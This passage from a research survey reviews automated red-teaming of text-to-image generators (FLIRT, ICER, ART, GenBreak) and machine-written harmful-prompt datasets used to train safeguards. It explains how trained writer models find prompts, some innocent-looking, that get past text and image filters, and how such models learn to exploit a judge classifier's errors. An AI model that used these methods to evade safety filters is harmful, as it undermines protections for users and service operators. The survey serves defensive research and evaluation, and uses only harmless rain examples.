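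More detailed exemplars and instructions also raised the success rate. When both were detailed, the scoring strategy succeeded 93.2 percent of the time on unprotected Stable Diffusion. The rate fell to 79.3 percent with plainer exemplars, and to 69.5 percent when the instruction was plainer too. This may be because a detailed prompt leaves the generator less room to draw something harmless.

The starting set affected the scoring rule less than the other three rules. Across the three starting sets, the standard deviation of the scoring rule's success rate was at most 13.5 percentage points on any target. For each of the other three rules, it was at least 20 points on some target, so a single run with one starting set can be quite misleading about them.

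The team also measured how much the new prompts differed from the exemplars, using ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. Many new prompts overlapped little with any starting exemplar, whereas variants made by swapping and deleting words stayed close. But some of the published prompts repeat a stock phrase from the exemplars word for word, and prompts with low overlap can still share a theme, as the monsoon prompts show.

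Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *From Seed to Harvest*, separated the effect of the starting prompt from that of the instructions. They had four language models write variants of 1,000 prompts people had written for *Adversarial Nibbler*. The models received a human prompt, a general description of one approach the human testers had used, or both. The table shows the share of pictures flagged by each of three classifiers and the number of different places named in the prompts.

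| Prompts | NudeNet | Stable Diffusion's image checker | Q16 | Places named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 41.1% | 15.4% | 18.4% | 58 |
| From a human prompt only | 40.0% | 3.0% | 16.7% | 186 |
| From a description only | 51.4% | 1.5% | 12.5% | 130 |
| From both | 30.8% | 36.3% | 11.7% | 535 |

Quaye and colleagues consider the combination the most consistent, but it ranks first on one classifier and last on the other two. Its count of places also makes it look better than it is, because the set contains 27,650 prompts, more than 26 times as many as the human set or the description-only set, and one of the seven descriptions included an instruction to vary the location. Quaye and colleagues warn that if the human prompts lack variety, the expansion may repeat or amplify their biases. Generating more prompts from the same examples therefore does not necessarily cover more kinds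 of failure.

### ICER and the record of each exemplar

FLIRT doesn't keep exemplars that leave its list, even if they might have been useful later. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* (Chin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces ICER, which keeps successful attempts in a growing store. ICER treats the choice of exemplars as a bandit problem, like a gambler's choice among slot machines with unknown odds. Always playing the machine that has paid best so far may mean missing a better one, while trying all of them equally wastes money on bad ones.

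ICER favours exemplars that have often helped in earlier attempts, but it sometimes picks one that has rarely been tried, because that exemplar's success rate is still uncertain. An exemplar that has helped in 12 of 20 attempts probably has a success rate of about 60 percent, while one that has helped in one of two might be much better or much worse. ICER updates an exemplar's record after each result. It found more failures than seven earlier methods in six versions of Stable Diffusion with added safeguards, and its prompts were more varied than when it used fixed exemplars.

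### ART and the ordinary user

Most of FLIRT's prompts are open requests for harmful images. *ART* (2024) examines the risk that people get harmful images they did not want. Its method searches for prompts that appear innocent but cause the target to generate violent, sexual or otherwise harmful images.

Two models take turns revising a prompt. The guide model, which can read both pictures and text, takes the latest prompt and the picture the target drew from it, and suggests how to bring the picture closer to a chosen category. The writer model then rewrites the prompt. For example, if the category is rain and the first picture shows a cat at a window, the guide model might suggest a gloomier scene. The writer model then adds dark clouds to the prompt, and the target draws raindrops on the glass although neither model mentioned rain. After 50 rounds, a group of judge models checks every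 prompt and its pictures.

The team showed neither model examples during the test because it had already fine-tuned both on examples. These came from Lexica, also the source of I2P, where the team searched for 81 keywords in I2P's seven categories. It kept 15,607 prompts that three text classifiers had passed but whose images at least one of three image classifiers had flagged. The writer model learned from the whole collection instead of from four prompts at a time, but the collection includes the patterns typical of Lexica prompts and the classifiers' errors.

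ART's success rate was 56.3 percent on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57.9 percent on version 2.1 and 63.3 percent on the larger XL version. The team generated five pictures for each prompt that passed the text classifiers, and counted the prompt as a success if any image classifier flagged at least one of them. By this generous rule, 78 percent of the innocent-looking prompts in the violence category succeeded on version 1.5, but the classifier that flagged the most pictures there, Q16, flagged only about a third of them. Under the same rule, ordinary captions from the MS COCO collection had a success rate of 6.3 percent, which the team attributes mainly to oversensitive classifiers.

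The comparison with ordinary captions shows that ART finds much more than false alarms. The 56 percent figure is not the risk ordinary users face, because the guide model pushes each prompt towards a harmful category for up to 50 rounds, which no ordinary user does. ART shows that a program can find innocent-looking prompts that produce harmful images, at about 20 seconds a round, but it does not measure how often people write such prompts by accident.

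The paper leaves FLIRT out of its comparison because every FLIRT prompt the team examined was itself harmful. A comparison might have been possible with FLIRT's option that favours inoffensive wording. The two success rates measure different things, so they do not show which method is better.

### Measuring variety

ART's prompts were more varied in every category than those of *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, according to both measures used in the earlier paper. Self-BLEU measures how much wording the prompts share. Embedding distance measures how much their meanings differ. A language model turns each prompt into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the measure is the average distance between pairs of embeddings.

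Self-BLEU does not account for meaning, so it can treat a prompt and its paraphrase as different although both describe the same scene. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) compared four near-identical sentences about a couple walking a dog in a park with four that described different situations. Self-BLEU scored the near-identical set as more diverse. Word-overlap measures also gave high diversity scores to sentences whose words the team had shuffled into nonsense. Embedding measures agreed more consistently with GPT-4o's ratings, which matched human judgements about 81 percent of the time.

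Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, had people write sets of sentences with either varied or similar content, using different words in both cases. Word-overlap measures could barely tell the two apart. Embedding measures did better, and human raters did best. They also found that raising a language model's temperature, which makes it choose less likely words, mostly changes the wording and not the content. A tester who raises the temperature to get more varied prompts may only get more paraphrases.

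*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that a set of prompts with a large average embedding distance need not cover many risk categories or styles of attack. Sets with very different numbers of themes can also have nearly the same average. Suppose half of a large set describes monsoon floods and half describes drizzle on a window, with a distance of 0.1 within each theme and 0.8 between them. The average distance is about 0.45. A large set with ten equally common themes averages about 0.46 if the distance is 0.1 within each theme and 0.5 between themes.

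In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) split diversity into three parts: how many categories a set contains, how evenly it covers them, and how different they are from each other. They tested 21 measures on data in which they changed one part at a time. Average pairwise distance, the most widely used measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three parts, and graph entropy did best overall.

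*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) found that many diversity scores change with the length of the texts, and advises against comparing scores when lengths differ. The examples shown to the model help set the length of its prompts, so switching to longer examples may change the score even if the range of scenes stays the same. Self-BLEU depended little on length, and the paper still recommends it alongside other measures.

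Self-BLEU also remains common because researchers want to compare their results with older ones. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) gives this reason for using it as its main measure. The paper uses a version that compares only single words, and supplements it with embedding distances.

### Why prompts collapse, and what slows it

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* attributes collapse to a reward that measures only whether prompts succeed. Once the model has found a few prompts that work, repeating them earns as much reward as finding new ones. The paper therefore adds a reward for novelty, which falls as a prompt becomes more similar, in wording or meaning, to those the model has already written. FLIRT's variety objective is narrower because it compares a new prompt only with the handful of exemplars on its list.

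Newer models also lose variety in the prompts they write. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained a model with 14 billion parameters to write prompts that make another language model misbehave, and rewarded it only for success. In three runs of 24 updates each, the success rate rose by 58 to 81 percentage points while the average embedding distance between prompts for the same task fell by 37 to 39 percent. In two of the runs, the distance first rose well above its starting value, so a tester checking only the early updates would have concluded that variety was increasing.

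Collapse can also happen without any reward. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) describes how a language model's output becomes less varied when a program repeatedly sends it the same request. The requests don't include earlier outputs, so the model has no record of what it has already written. The paper's remedy is to store earlier outputs, reject new ones that are nearly the same, discard predictable ideas, and change each request to steer the model towards subjects it has not covered.

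## 2023 to 2025: large machine-written prompt sets for building and testing safeguards

FLIRT and ICER search for prompts that make a particular target fail, but developers training a safeguard need a large, fixed set of harmful text, ideally with harmless text for comparison. Collecting real unsafe captions and pictures on that scale raises ethical and practical problems, so from 2023 several groups had language models write the text in bulk.

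Three of these sets recur in later research. *Safe-CLIP* (Poppi, Poppi and colleagues, 2023) introduced ViSU (Visual Safe-Unsafe), and *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoPro (Concepts and Prompts). *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced CoPro's successor, CoProV2. Some later work cites this paper under its earlier name, SafetyDPO.

| | ViSU | CoPro | CoProV2 |
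|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Captions of everyday photographs | 723 harmful concepts | The same 723 concepts |
| Writer model | Llama 2-Chat, fine-tuned | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral-Nemo |
| Categories | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Size | About 165,000 pairs | 56,526 pairs | 23,690 pairs |
| Pictures | Real safe ones, generated unsafe ones | None | Generated for both prompts |
| Safeguard built with it | A safer version of CLIP | A prompt filter | An add-on to the generator's weights |

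### How the sets were written

Poppi and colleagues built ViSU by category transfer. They took captions from COCO and had a language model add harmful content to each one, with the harm category chosen at random to keep the set balanced. An image generator then made a picture from each harmful caption. Each entry holds a photograph, its original caption, the harmful caption and the harmful picture.

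To keep the rewritings close to the original scene, the team fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat, an open model from Meta, on 100 hand-checked pairs, then trained it to prefer the better of two attempts. The ranking favoured captions that GPT-3.5 judged unsafe and that resembled the original in meaning. GPT-3.5 later rated 79.1 percent of the harmful captions unsafe, compared with 13.9 percent of I2P prompts. Because GPT-3.5 had also done part of the ranking, the fine-tuned model may have learned to write captions that GPT-3.5 in particular rates unsafe. The effect was probably small, since the share was already 75.0 percent before the ranking stage. The team gives the text only to verified researchers and withholds the unsafe pictures.

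CoPro starts from concepts instead of captions. For the stand-in category, the concepts might include "drizzle", "downpour" and "monsoon". The writer model composes a prompt around one concept, then removes the concept and leaves the rest unchanged. Liu and colleagues kept 145 of the concepts out of the training data to test their filter on unfamiliar ones. They also made two versions of each harmful prompt, one with a synonym in place of the concept and one designed to mislead the filter, which brought the total to 226,104 prompts.

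Stable Diffusion produced unsafe pictures from CoPro prompts only 23 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for I2P and 47 percent for the Unsafe Diffusion prompts. In *AlignGuard*, Liu and colleagues attributed the low rate to the language model that wrote the prompts. They used Mistral-Nemo and a new instruction to write prompts for the same concepts, which raised the rate to 43 percent. Researchers still test on the original set. In *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026), unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced unsafe pictures from CoPro prompts at an average rate of 22.3 percent, and only 12.0 percent in the sexual category.

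*Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) also found that the choice of writer model matters. Before building another paired set, the researchers had several models write harmful prompts and checked them with a safety classifier. The classifier flagged 94.2 percent of the prompts from GPT-4.1-mini as unsafe, compared with 82.1 percent of those from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

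The size of these sets is a poor guide to their variety. Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldCLIP*, compared several sets using the Vendi score, which estimates from embeddings how many clearly different items a set contains. I2P scored 99.9 and ViSU 44.7, although ViSU is about 35 times as large. But Self-BLEU, which measures repeated wording, was lower for ViSU (0.304) than for I2P (0.395). ViSU may therefore describe a narrower range of scenes in more varied words.

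### The same street with and without rain

A matched pair is two prompts for the same scene, one with the harm and one without. For the stand-in category, a pair might be "A cyclist passes a row of parked cars in heavy rain" and "A cyclist passes a row of parked cars".

Suppose a very simple filter gives each element of a scene a weight *w* and blocks a prompt if the total is high enough. The two totals are:

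Rainy prompt: *w*(cyclist) + *w*(cars) + *w*(rain)

Dry prompt: *w*(cyclist) + *w*(cars)

The cyclist and the cars cancel out, leaving a difference of *w*(rain), so the filter can separate the two prompts only by giving rain a positive weight. Without pairs, the rainy training prompts might all show streets and the dry ones all show kitchens. A high weight on cars would then separate them perfectly, but the filter would block a prompt for a sunny street and allow one for rain on a kitchen window.

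Pairs are just as useful in a test, because a filter that blocks every street scene would get a perfect score if the test contained only rainy prompts.

Latent Guard, the filter built with CoPro, trains on such pairs. It checks a prompt against a list of forbidden concepts, as a simple word filter does, but it compares embeddings and can therefore recognise a concept in other words. A small network places the prompt *p* and each concept *c* in a shared space, and the prompt passes only if

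distance(*c*, *p*) ≥ γ for every concept *c* on the list,

where γ is a threshold. During training, the network moves a concept closer to the harmful prompt written around it and away from that prompt's cleaned partner, as well as from the other prompts in the batch. An operator can later add a concept to the list without retraining.

The team also trained a version of the filter without the safe prompts. It compared the two versions by AUC, the chance that a filter rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen safe one, where 0.5 is guessing. Without the safe prompts, AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.922 on prompts that named the concept outright, and from 0.914 to 0.607 on prompts that replaced it with a synonym. The filter clearly needed the safe prompts, but the experiment removed all of them at once, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the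 matching.

*AlignGuard* trains an image generator with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes one of two possible outputs more likely and the other less likely. For a harmful prompt, the preferred output is the picture generated from a cleaned version of the prompt, and the other is the harmful picture. A second part of the training objective makes the same safe picture the target for the cleaned prompt, so that the generator keeps its ability to follow ordinary requests.

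Liu and colleagues also tried other preferred pictures. After training, 21 percent of the results were still unsafe with a plain black picture, 16 percent with a warning sign over the unsafe picture, and 7 percent with the matched safe picture. A black picture differs from the harmful one in every respect, so the model can't learn from it which part was the problem. An unrelated safe picture would have been an even better comparison, because it would have isolated the effect of sharing a scene.

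The benefit of more pairs is less clear. Training on a tenth of CoProV2 left 10 percent of pictures unsafe, while a quarter left 16 percent and half left 17 percent. Training on the full set left the smallest share unsafe, and the resulting model's pictures also matched harmless prompts much better.

The same idea works for testing image checkers. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* edits only the unsafe region of a picture, keeping the composition and objects the same. If a checker classifies both versions the same way, its result did not depend on the unsafe content.

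### When the two halves don't match

Training on a pair of safe and harmful captions teaches a model the wrong distinction if the captions differ in more than the harm. In *SafeR-CLIP*, Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025) found many such pairs in ViSU, including one whose captions share little more than a table. They built a smaller test set, NSFWCaps, by having Llama 3 write harmful versions of captions from another photograph collection and keeping the 1,000 best-matched pairs from about 4,500 candidates. The average similarity between paired captions, measured with an embedding model, was 0.81 in NSFWCaps and 0.62 in ViSU.

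A harmful half may also be harmless. ViSU labels everything its models generated as unsafe, but a caption about fraud may produce a picture of an ordinary office. *ShieldCLIP* measured how often such things happen in ViSUv2, a new set of 195,000 entries in 28 categories. Classifiers labelled each generated caption and each generated picture separately:

| | Safe picture | Unsafe picture |
|---|---|---|
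| Safe caption | 8.8% | 8.4% |
| Unsafe caption | 30.5% | 52.3% |

Labelling every generated pair unsafe, as in ViSU, would have given 47.7 percent of the pairs at least one wrong label. The team instead labelled captions and pictures separately. In a human check of 1,000 pairs, people agreed with 86 percent of the caption labels and 81 percent of the picture labels.

Poor matches may also damage a safeguard's handling of harmless material. Safe-CLIP is a version of CLIP that treats a harmful caption as if it were its safe partner. If the partner describes something unrelated, the model learns to confuse the two scenes. On 11 standard image-recognition tests, Safe-CLIP's average accuracy was 52.2 percent, compared with 74.3 percent for the original CLIP. Fine-tuning on safe data alone lowered CLIP's average to 67.3 percent, so the harmful pairs account for only part of the loss. SafeR-CLIP,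 which matches each harmful caption with the most similar safe caption in the whole set and makes other changes to the training, reached 60.2 percent.

Image generators that use these models also lose accuracy. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) measured this with TIFA, which checks whether a picture contains the objects, colours and quantities requested in the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 76.3 out of 100. With Safe-CLIP as its text encoder it scored 60.1, and with SafeR-CLIP 60.7, so the better matching brought almost no improvement. Broader quality scores can miss such losses. Another safeguard, DES, improved on the standard measure of image realism while its TIFA score fell by 6 percent.

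### Results on prompts from other sources

All three safeguards did worse on prompts that people had written. Latent Guard correctly classified 86.8 percent of the CoPro test prompts that named a concept it had trained on. Its accuracy was 79.4 percent on the Unsafe Diffusion prompts and 70.1 percent on a mixture of I2P prompts and ordinary captions. The team chose a new threshold for each outside set, which a service facing unknown requests could not do. But the test counted every I2P prompt as unsafe, although many produce acceptable pictures, so some of the apparent errors were reasonable.

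Safe-CLIP cut the share of unsafe pictures from 26.2 to 3.6 percent on ViSU prompts, but only from 35.7 to 22.2 percent on I2P. AlignGuard generalized better to other prompt sets. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it lowered the rate from 51 to 7 percent on its own test prompts, from 36 to 11 percent on I2P, and from 52 to 16 percent on the Unsafe Diffusion prompts. On the larger Stable Diffusion XL, the I2P rate fell from 31 to 8 percent.

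In 2026, Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues did better still with a narrower safeguard, trained on 6,911 pairs from CoPro's sexual category. On I2P's sexual prompts, it cut the share of unsafe pictures from 34.3 to 1.2 percent, while Safe-CLIP cut it only to 24.0 percent. The new safeguard also kept a TIFA score of 75.4, close to the original model's. It covers only one category, and NudeNet was the only check on the pictures, but the result shows that training on machine-written prompts can work well against prompts by real users.

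### Does a safeguard learn the writer model's style?

When one model writes both the training prompts and the test prompts, a safeguard can score well by recognising how that model writes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on a text filter, says that machine-written prompts tend to be grammatically uniform, overly explicit and unlike what real users type, so a filter trained on them may learn these features instead of the policy. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) warns that detectors can also rely on unusual lengths or a lack of variety in generated text.

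In ViSU, people wrote all the safe captions and a language model wrote all the harmful ones, so authorship alone is enough to tell them apart. In CoPro and CoProV2, a language model wrote both halves of each pair, so writing style is a weaker clue to which half is harmful.

A safeguard may do worse on I2P because I2P is harder, rather than because the safeguard has learned the style of its training prompts. *ShieldCLIP* includes a useful control, the safety guidance of Schramowski and colleagues, which works during generation and needs no training prompts. The table gives the share of Stable Diffusion 1.4 pictures that Q16 and NudeNet judged unsafe.

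| Safeguard | Training prompts | ViSU | ViSUv2 | I2P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 25.4% | 38.1% |
| Strong safety guidance | None | 4.8% | 4.1% | 11.8% |
| Safe-CLIP | ViSU | 4.1% | 6.1% | 21.8% |
| SafeR-CLIP | ViSU, matched again | 6.9% | 7.5% | 16.8% |
| AlignGuard | CoProV2 | 2.7% | 2.8% | 11.4% |
| ShieldCLIP | ViSUv2 | 1.2% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

Safety guidance removed 80 percent of the unsafe pictures on ViSU and 69 percent on I2P. It could not have learned ViSU's style, so I2P is somewhat harder, perhaps because its prompts seldom name the harm openly. Safe-CLIP removed 83 percent on ViSU and 43 percent on I2P. This 40-point drop is far larger than the 11-point drop for safety guidance, so I2P's difficulty does not explain most of it. The most likely explanation for the rest is that Safe-CLIP depends on features of ViSU.

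The ShieldCLIP safeguard was trained on ViSUv2, which also starts from captions written by people, yet it removed 96 percent of unsafe pictures on that set and 91 percent on I2P. About 17 percent of the generated captions in ViSUv2 are labeled "safe", and the training leaves those alone, so a machine-written caption is no longer always harmful. This may have helped, but ShieldCLIP differs from Safe-CLIP in other ways too.

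The retest of AlignGuard by Xiang and colleagues allows a similar comparison, this time with safety guidance at its maximum setting:

| Test prompts | No safeguard | AlignGuard | Maximum safety guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoProV2 | 28.2% | 4.2% | 7.1% |
| I2P | 42.2% | 13.7% | 12.7% |
| Unsafe Diffusion | 52.3% | 16.7% | 15.7% |

AlignGuard did modestly better than safety guidance on the set that supplied its training prompts and slightly worse on the two sets written by people. Without protection, the rate for CoProV2 was much lower here than the 51 percent reported in *AlignGuard*, although both tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the same two classifiers. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare even when the setups look identical.

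In *AlignGuard*, Liu and colleagues trained a separate add-on for each category before merging them. The add-on trained on hate prompts reduced the rate of unsafe pictures for sexual prompts from 54 to 11 percent, while the one trained on sexual prompts reduced it to 16 percent. They suggest that pictures in different categories share visual features. Another possible explanation is that the add-on learned the style of the language model that wrote the prompts for every category.

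*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) had language models rewrite 200 harmful 4chan posts, 184 of which remained harmful after rewriting, and found no significant difference in how other language models responded to the originals and the rewrites. This supports using machine-written text to test a model, but none of the tested models had been trained on such text, so the experiment does not show what a safeguard learns from it in training.

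*HaloGuard 1.0* tries to keep style from giving away which prompts are harmful. Its writer model imitates the length, tone and vocabulary of a realistic request, and produces each harmful prompt together with a harmless twin in the same style. The more common remedy is to test on prompts from other sources. *SPOT* fits its safeguard to 1,000 unsafe examples from CoProV2 and tests it on I2P and the Unsafe Diffusion prompts. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) tests one safeguard on I2P, CoPro and ViSU. For text detectors, *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* recommends testing on real harmful content before deployment, because held-out machine-written examples share the quirks of the training examples.

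ViSUv2, a second machine-written set, is a weaker check than a set built from separate sources would be, because it overlaps with the training material of both Safe-CLIP and AlignGuard. It takes most of its captions from the same collection as ViSU and its concepts from CoPro. AlignGuard removed 89 percent of unsafe pictures on ViSU and on ViSUv2, but only 70 percent on I2P.

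## 2025: writing nudity, violence and hate prompts from a single example

ViSU, CoPro and CoProV2 pair harmful text with harmless text so that a safeguard can learn the difference. *GenBreak*, by Wang and colleagues, instead pairs harmful prompts with other harmful prompts in its Category Rewrite Dataset. The pairs are used to train a small language model to read one prompt about nudity, violence or hate and write a different prompt in the same category.

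A single example does not show which of its features new prompts should share. Given only "A drizzle falls on a quiet harbour", a model could write more prompts about rain, more about harbours or more short sentences. FLIRT gives its writer model four exemplars, and the features they share narrow the possibilities. Wang and colleagues instead fine-tuned their model beforehand on thousands of pairs that show which features of an example to keep.

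### Building the pairs

Gemini 2.0 Flash, a commercial language model from Google, wrote 2,000 prompts for each of the three categories. In each category, Wang and colleagues used 500 prompts as seeds and kept the other 1,500 as candidates. They paired each seed with 10 candidates drawn at random from the same category. The model being trained receives the seed as input and learns to write the candidate.

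| | Per category | All three categories |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by Gemini | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Seeds | 500 | 1,500 |
| Candidates | 1,500 | 4,500 |
| Pairs | 5,000 | 15,000 |

Making pairs this way takes little work. For ViSU, a language model had to write a new harmful caption for every entry, and each caption was useful only if it stayed close to the original scene. Here Gemini wrote each text once and the texts were paired at random, so no pair could fail for being a poor match.

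The dataset has no harmless prompts, so it is of little use for training a filter or measuring over-refusal.

### What random pairing teaches

The table uses a harmless category, rain, to show how the pairing affects what the model learns. For the seed "Rain drums on the roof of a greenhouse", it compares three outputs drawn at random from a collection of rain prompts with three paraphrases.

| Random pairing | Paraphrase pairing |
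|---|---|
| "A cyclist waits under a bridge during a cloudburst" | "A greenhouse roof rattles in the rain" |
| "Puddles spread across an empty tennis court" | "Raindrops beat on the glass above the seedlings" |
| "A shepherd leads his flock down a wet hillside" | "A shower hammers the panes of a greenhouse" |

A model trained on many random pairs learns to keep the rain and change everything else, while a model trained on paraphrases also learns to keep the greenhouse.

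Fine-tuning adjusts the model to make the listed outputs more likely. In symbols, it minimises

−Σ log *P*(output | seed),

where the sum runs over all the pairs. With random pairing, every candidate in a category is equally likely to follow every seed. The only information in the seed that helps to predict the output of a new pair is therefore the category. The model does best on new pairs if it ignores the rest of the seed and writes a typical prompt from the category.

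The model could also memorise the training pairs. A model that has learned only the category can at best give each candidate a probability of 1 in 1,500, but one that has memorised the 10 candidates paired with a seed can give each of them 1 in 10. Memorising therefore improves the training score without helping on seeds the model has never seen. Testing on pairs left out of training would reveal the problem, because the score on those pairs would stop improving or get worse.

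One disadvantage of random pairing is that it can make the prompts less varied. A model that paraphrases 500 different scenes returns roughly 500 different scenes, but one that has learned to ignore the scene generates each prompt from the category alone. If it is strongly biased toward monsoon floods, it may write about floods for all 500 seeds.

The pairs also cannot be more varied than the prompts Gemini wrote. If the prompts fall into themes with shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance that a random pair has the same theme in both halves is

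*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …

If ten themes are equally common, two randomly drawn prompts have a 10 percent chance of sharing a theme. If one theme makes up 70 percent of the prompts and three others make up 10 percent each, the chance is 52 percent, so more than half of the pairs would show the model another version of the same theme.

The model also learns any pattern that all the candidates share. Gemini wrote both halves of every pair, so the candidates share its style as well as their subject.

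### Fewer than 6,000 different prompts

The figure of 15,000 pairs makes the dataset sound larger than it is. In each category, 5,000 pairs draw on 1,500 candidates, so each candidate appears 3.3 times on average. The draw is uneven, and some candidates never appear at all. One seed misses a given candidate with probability 1,490/1,500, and all 500 seeds miss it with probability

(1,490/1,500)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.035.

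That is about 53 of the 1,500 candidates. By the same reasoning, about 180 appear once and about 80 appear seven times or more.

The pairs in one category therefore contain roughly 1,447 candidates and 500 seeds, or 1,947 different prompts, for a total of about 5,840 across the three categories. Matching each seed with 20 candidates instead of 10 would double the number of pairs but add only about 51 different prompts per category.

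Reusing prompts also repeats any mistakes in them. If 5 percent of the candidates in a category failed to describe what they should, those 75 prompts would appear in about 250 pairs. Fewer than a quarter of CoPro's harmful prompts produced unsafe pictures, so this is a real concern with machine-written prompts.

Even so, 15,000 pairs are more useful than 1,500 pairs in which each seed has one partner. With only one partner per seed, the model could easily learn a coincidence as a rule, for example if a greenhouse seed was paired with a prompt about a garden. Ten unrelated partners per seed make such coincidences much less likely to matter.

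### Preparing a small model for further training

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the writer model, a version of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, on the Category Rewrite Dataset. They then fine-tuned it on a second dataset, which came from repeated trials against Stable Diffusion 2.1. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote prompts for an open image generator protected by text and image filters and received a reward based on the results. They trained a separate writer model for each combination of generator and category.

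Reinforcement learning needs a model that already succeeds now and then. The method here, called GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), has the model write a group of prompts for the same seed and compares each prompt's reward with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If every prompt in a group fails and gets no reward, each reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

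A model's initial success rate strongly affects how often a group of its prompts contains a success. Suppose, for illustration, that a model writes groups of eight prompts for a picture of rain. If 1 percent of its prompts succeed, about 8 percent of the groups contain a success, compared with 83 percent if 20 percent succeed. A model that refuses harmful requests, as most instruction-following models do to some degree, starts with a success rate near zero. Fine-tuning can reduce its refusals and teach it the form that harmful prompts take.

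The reward also included terms for variety in wording, meaning and pictures. When Wang and colleagues removed these terms, training settled too early on a narrow range of prompts.

### Results on commercial services

Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on three commercial image services, where 30 to 70 percent of the nudity prompts produced a picture judged harmful in a single attempt. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 22 to 40 percent for the lowest and 60 to 78 percent for the highest, so the difference between those two services is too large to be chance. The single-attempt rule is stricter than ART's, which counted a success if any of five pictures was harmful.

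For violence and hate, the rates on the two services tested were between 65 and 80 percent. The service that had done best on nudity did worse than the other on both. With 100 prompts per figure, the 10-point gap for hate could easily be chance, and the 13-point gap for violence is only just beyond what chance would explain. But the 40-point advantage on nudity clearly did not extend to the other categories, so a buyer who compared the two services on nudity alone would have learned little about how they handle violence or hate.

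The confidence intervals cover only the chance variation in which 100 prompts were sampled. They are calculated as if the judge was right about every picture, so they would be just as narrow if it had made the same mistake throughout.

This is a better test than one on the open generator because the writer models were trained without the services and had never received feedback from their filters. Many of the prompts still worked. But the results date from 2025, and a service can change its generator or filters at any time without telling its users.

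### The same judges for training and scoring

The classifiers that scored the pictures also supplied part of the reward during training. As in FLIRT, prompts that exploit a classifier's consistent mistakes therefore score well, which can inflate the success rate considerably.

Suppose a classifier flags every picture of rain but also 1 in 20 dry pictures, mostly those with shiny floors. In an ordinary batch of 40 rainy and 60 dry pictures, it flags 43, and only 3 of those are wrong. Now suppose a writer model is rewarded for each flagged picture and learns to ask for shiny floors as well as rain. If half of its 100 prompts ask for rain and half for shiny floors, the classifier flags all 100 pictures, giving a measured success rate of 100 percent when the true rate is 50 percent. Checking the classifier on the ordinary batch would not have predicted this error, because that batch contained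 few shiny floors.

To guard against this, Wang and colleagues combined several classifiers: NudeNet, the Multi-headed Safety Classifier from *Unsafe Diffusion*, and LLaVAGuard, a model that reads pictures and text together. A mistake then earns the full reward only if all the classifiers make it. They also compared the combined scores with human ratings and found a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so most of the successes were probably not false alarms. But a correlation measures how well the scores rank pictures from mild to severe, not how often people would agree that a picture counted as harmful is harmful.

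The precaution is weakest for hate. NudeNet detects only nudity, and the Multi-headed Safety Classifier was trained on a labelled collection with just 35 hateful pictures. In the test on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 84.6 percent of the hate prompts counted as successes, but the pictures had an average toxicity score of only 0.54, compared with 0.81 for nudity and 0.88 for violence. The success rate for hate therefore probably depends more than the other two on the cutoff Wang and colleagues chose for counting a picture as harmful.

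Reusing the judges also makes comparisons with other methods less fair, because the other writer models had not trained on those judges' scores. For nudity, the new method reached 70 percent on one service and 30 percent on another, compared with 8 and 11 percent for an earlier method. If half of the new method's successes were false alarms and all of the earlier method's were real, the first comparison would become 35 to 8, still a large advantage, but the second would become 15 to 11, a gap too small to be conclusive with 100 prompts each.

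Later researchers took more care in choosing a judge. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, compared three image checkers, including the one from *Unsafe Diffusion*, with human labels before choosing one. *RISE* (2026), which tests production image models, revised its success criteria after pilot runs produced false alarms and prompts that exploited the judge, then froze the criteria before making the comparisons it reports. Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Open Models, Open Risks*, found that scores based only on automatic detectors substantially overestimate the practical risk from open models. They studied a different group of systems, but their finding is a reason to read the GenBreak percentages as upper estimates.

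### The same seeds for training and testing

To test the writer models on open generators, Wang and colleagues had them rewrite the seeds used in training. This reuse matters less for a writer model than for a classifier, where it would be a serious fault because the classifier could have memorised the right answers. A writer model produces a new prompt, and if that prompt leads to a harmful picture, it has exposed a weakness in the generator whichever seed it came from.

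It is unclear how well the writer models would do with new seeds. During reinforcement learning, a model can find a prompt that works for a particular seed and learn to return something close to it whenever that seed comes up. Its success rate would then be higher on familiar seeds than on new ones. The random pairing gives some reason to expect a small difference, because it trains the model to rely little on the seed's details. But the reinforcement learning that followed could have reversed this effect.

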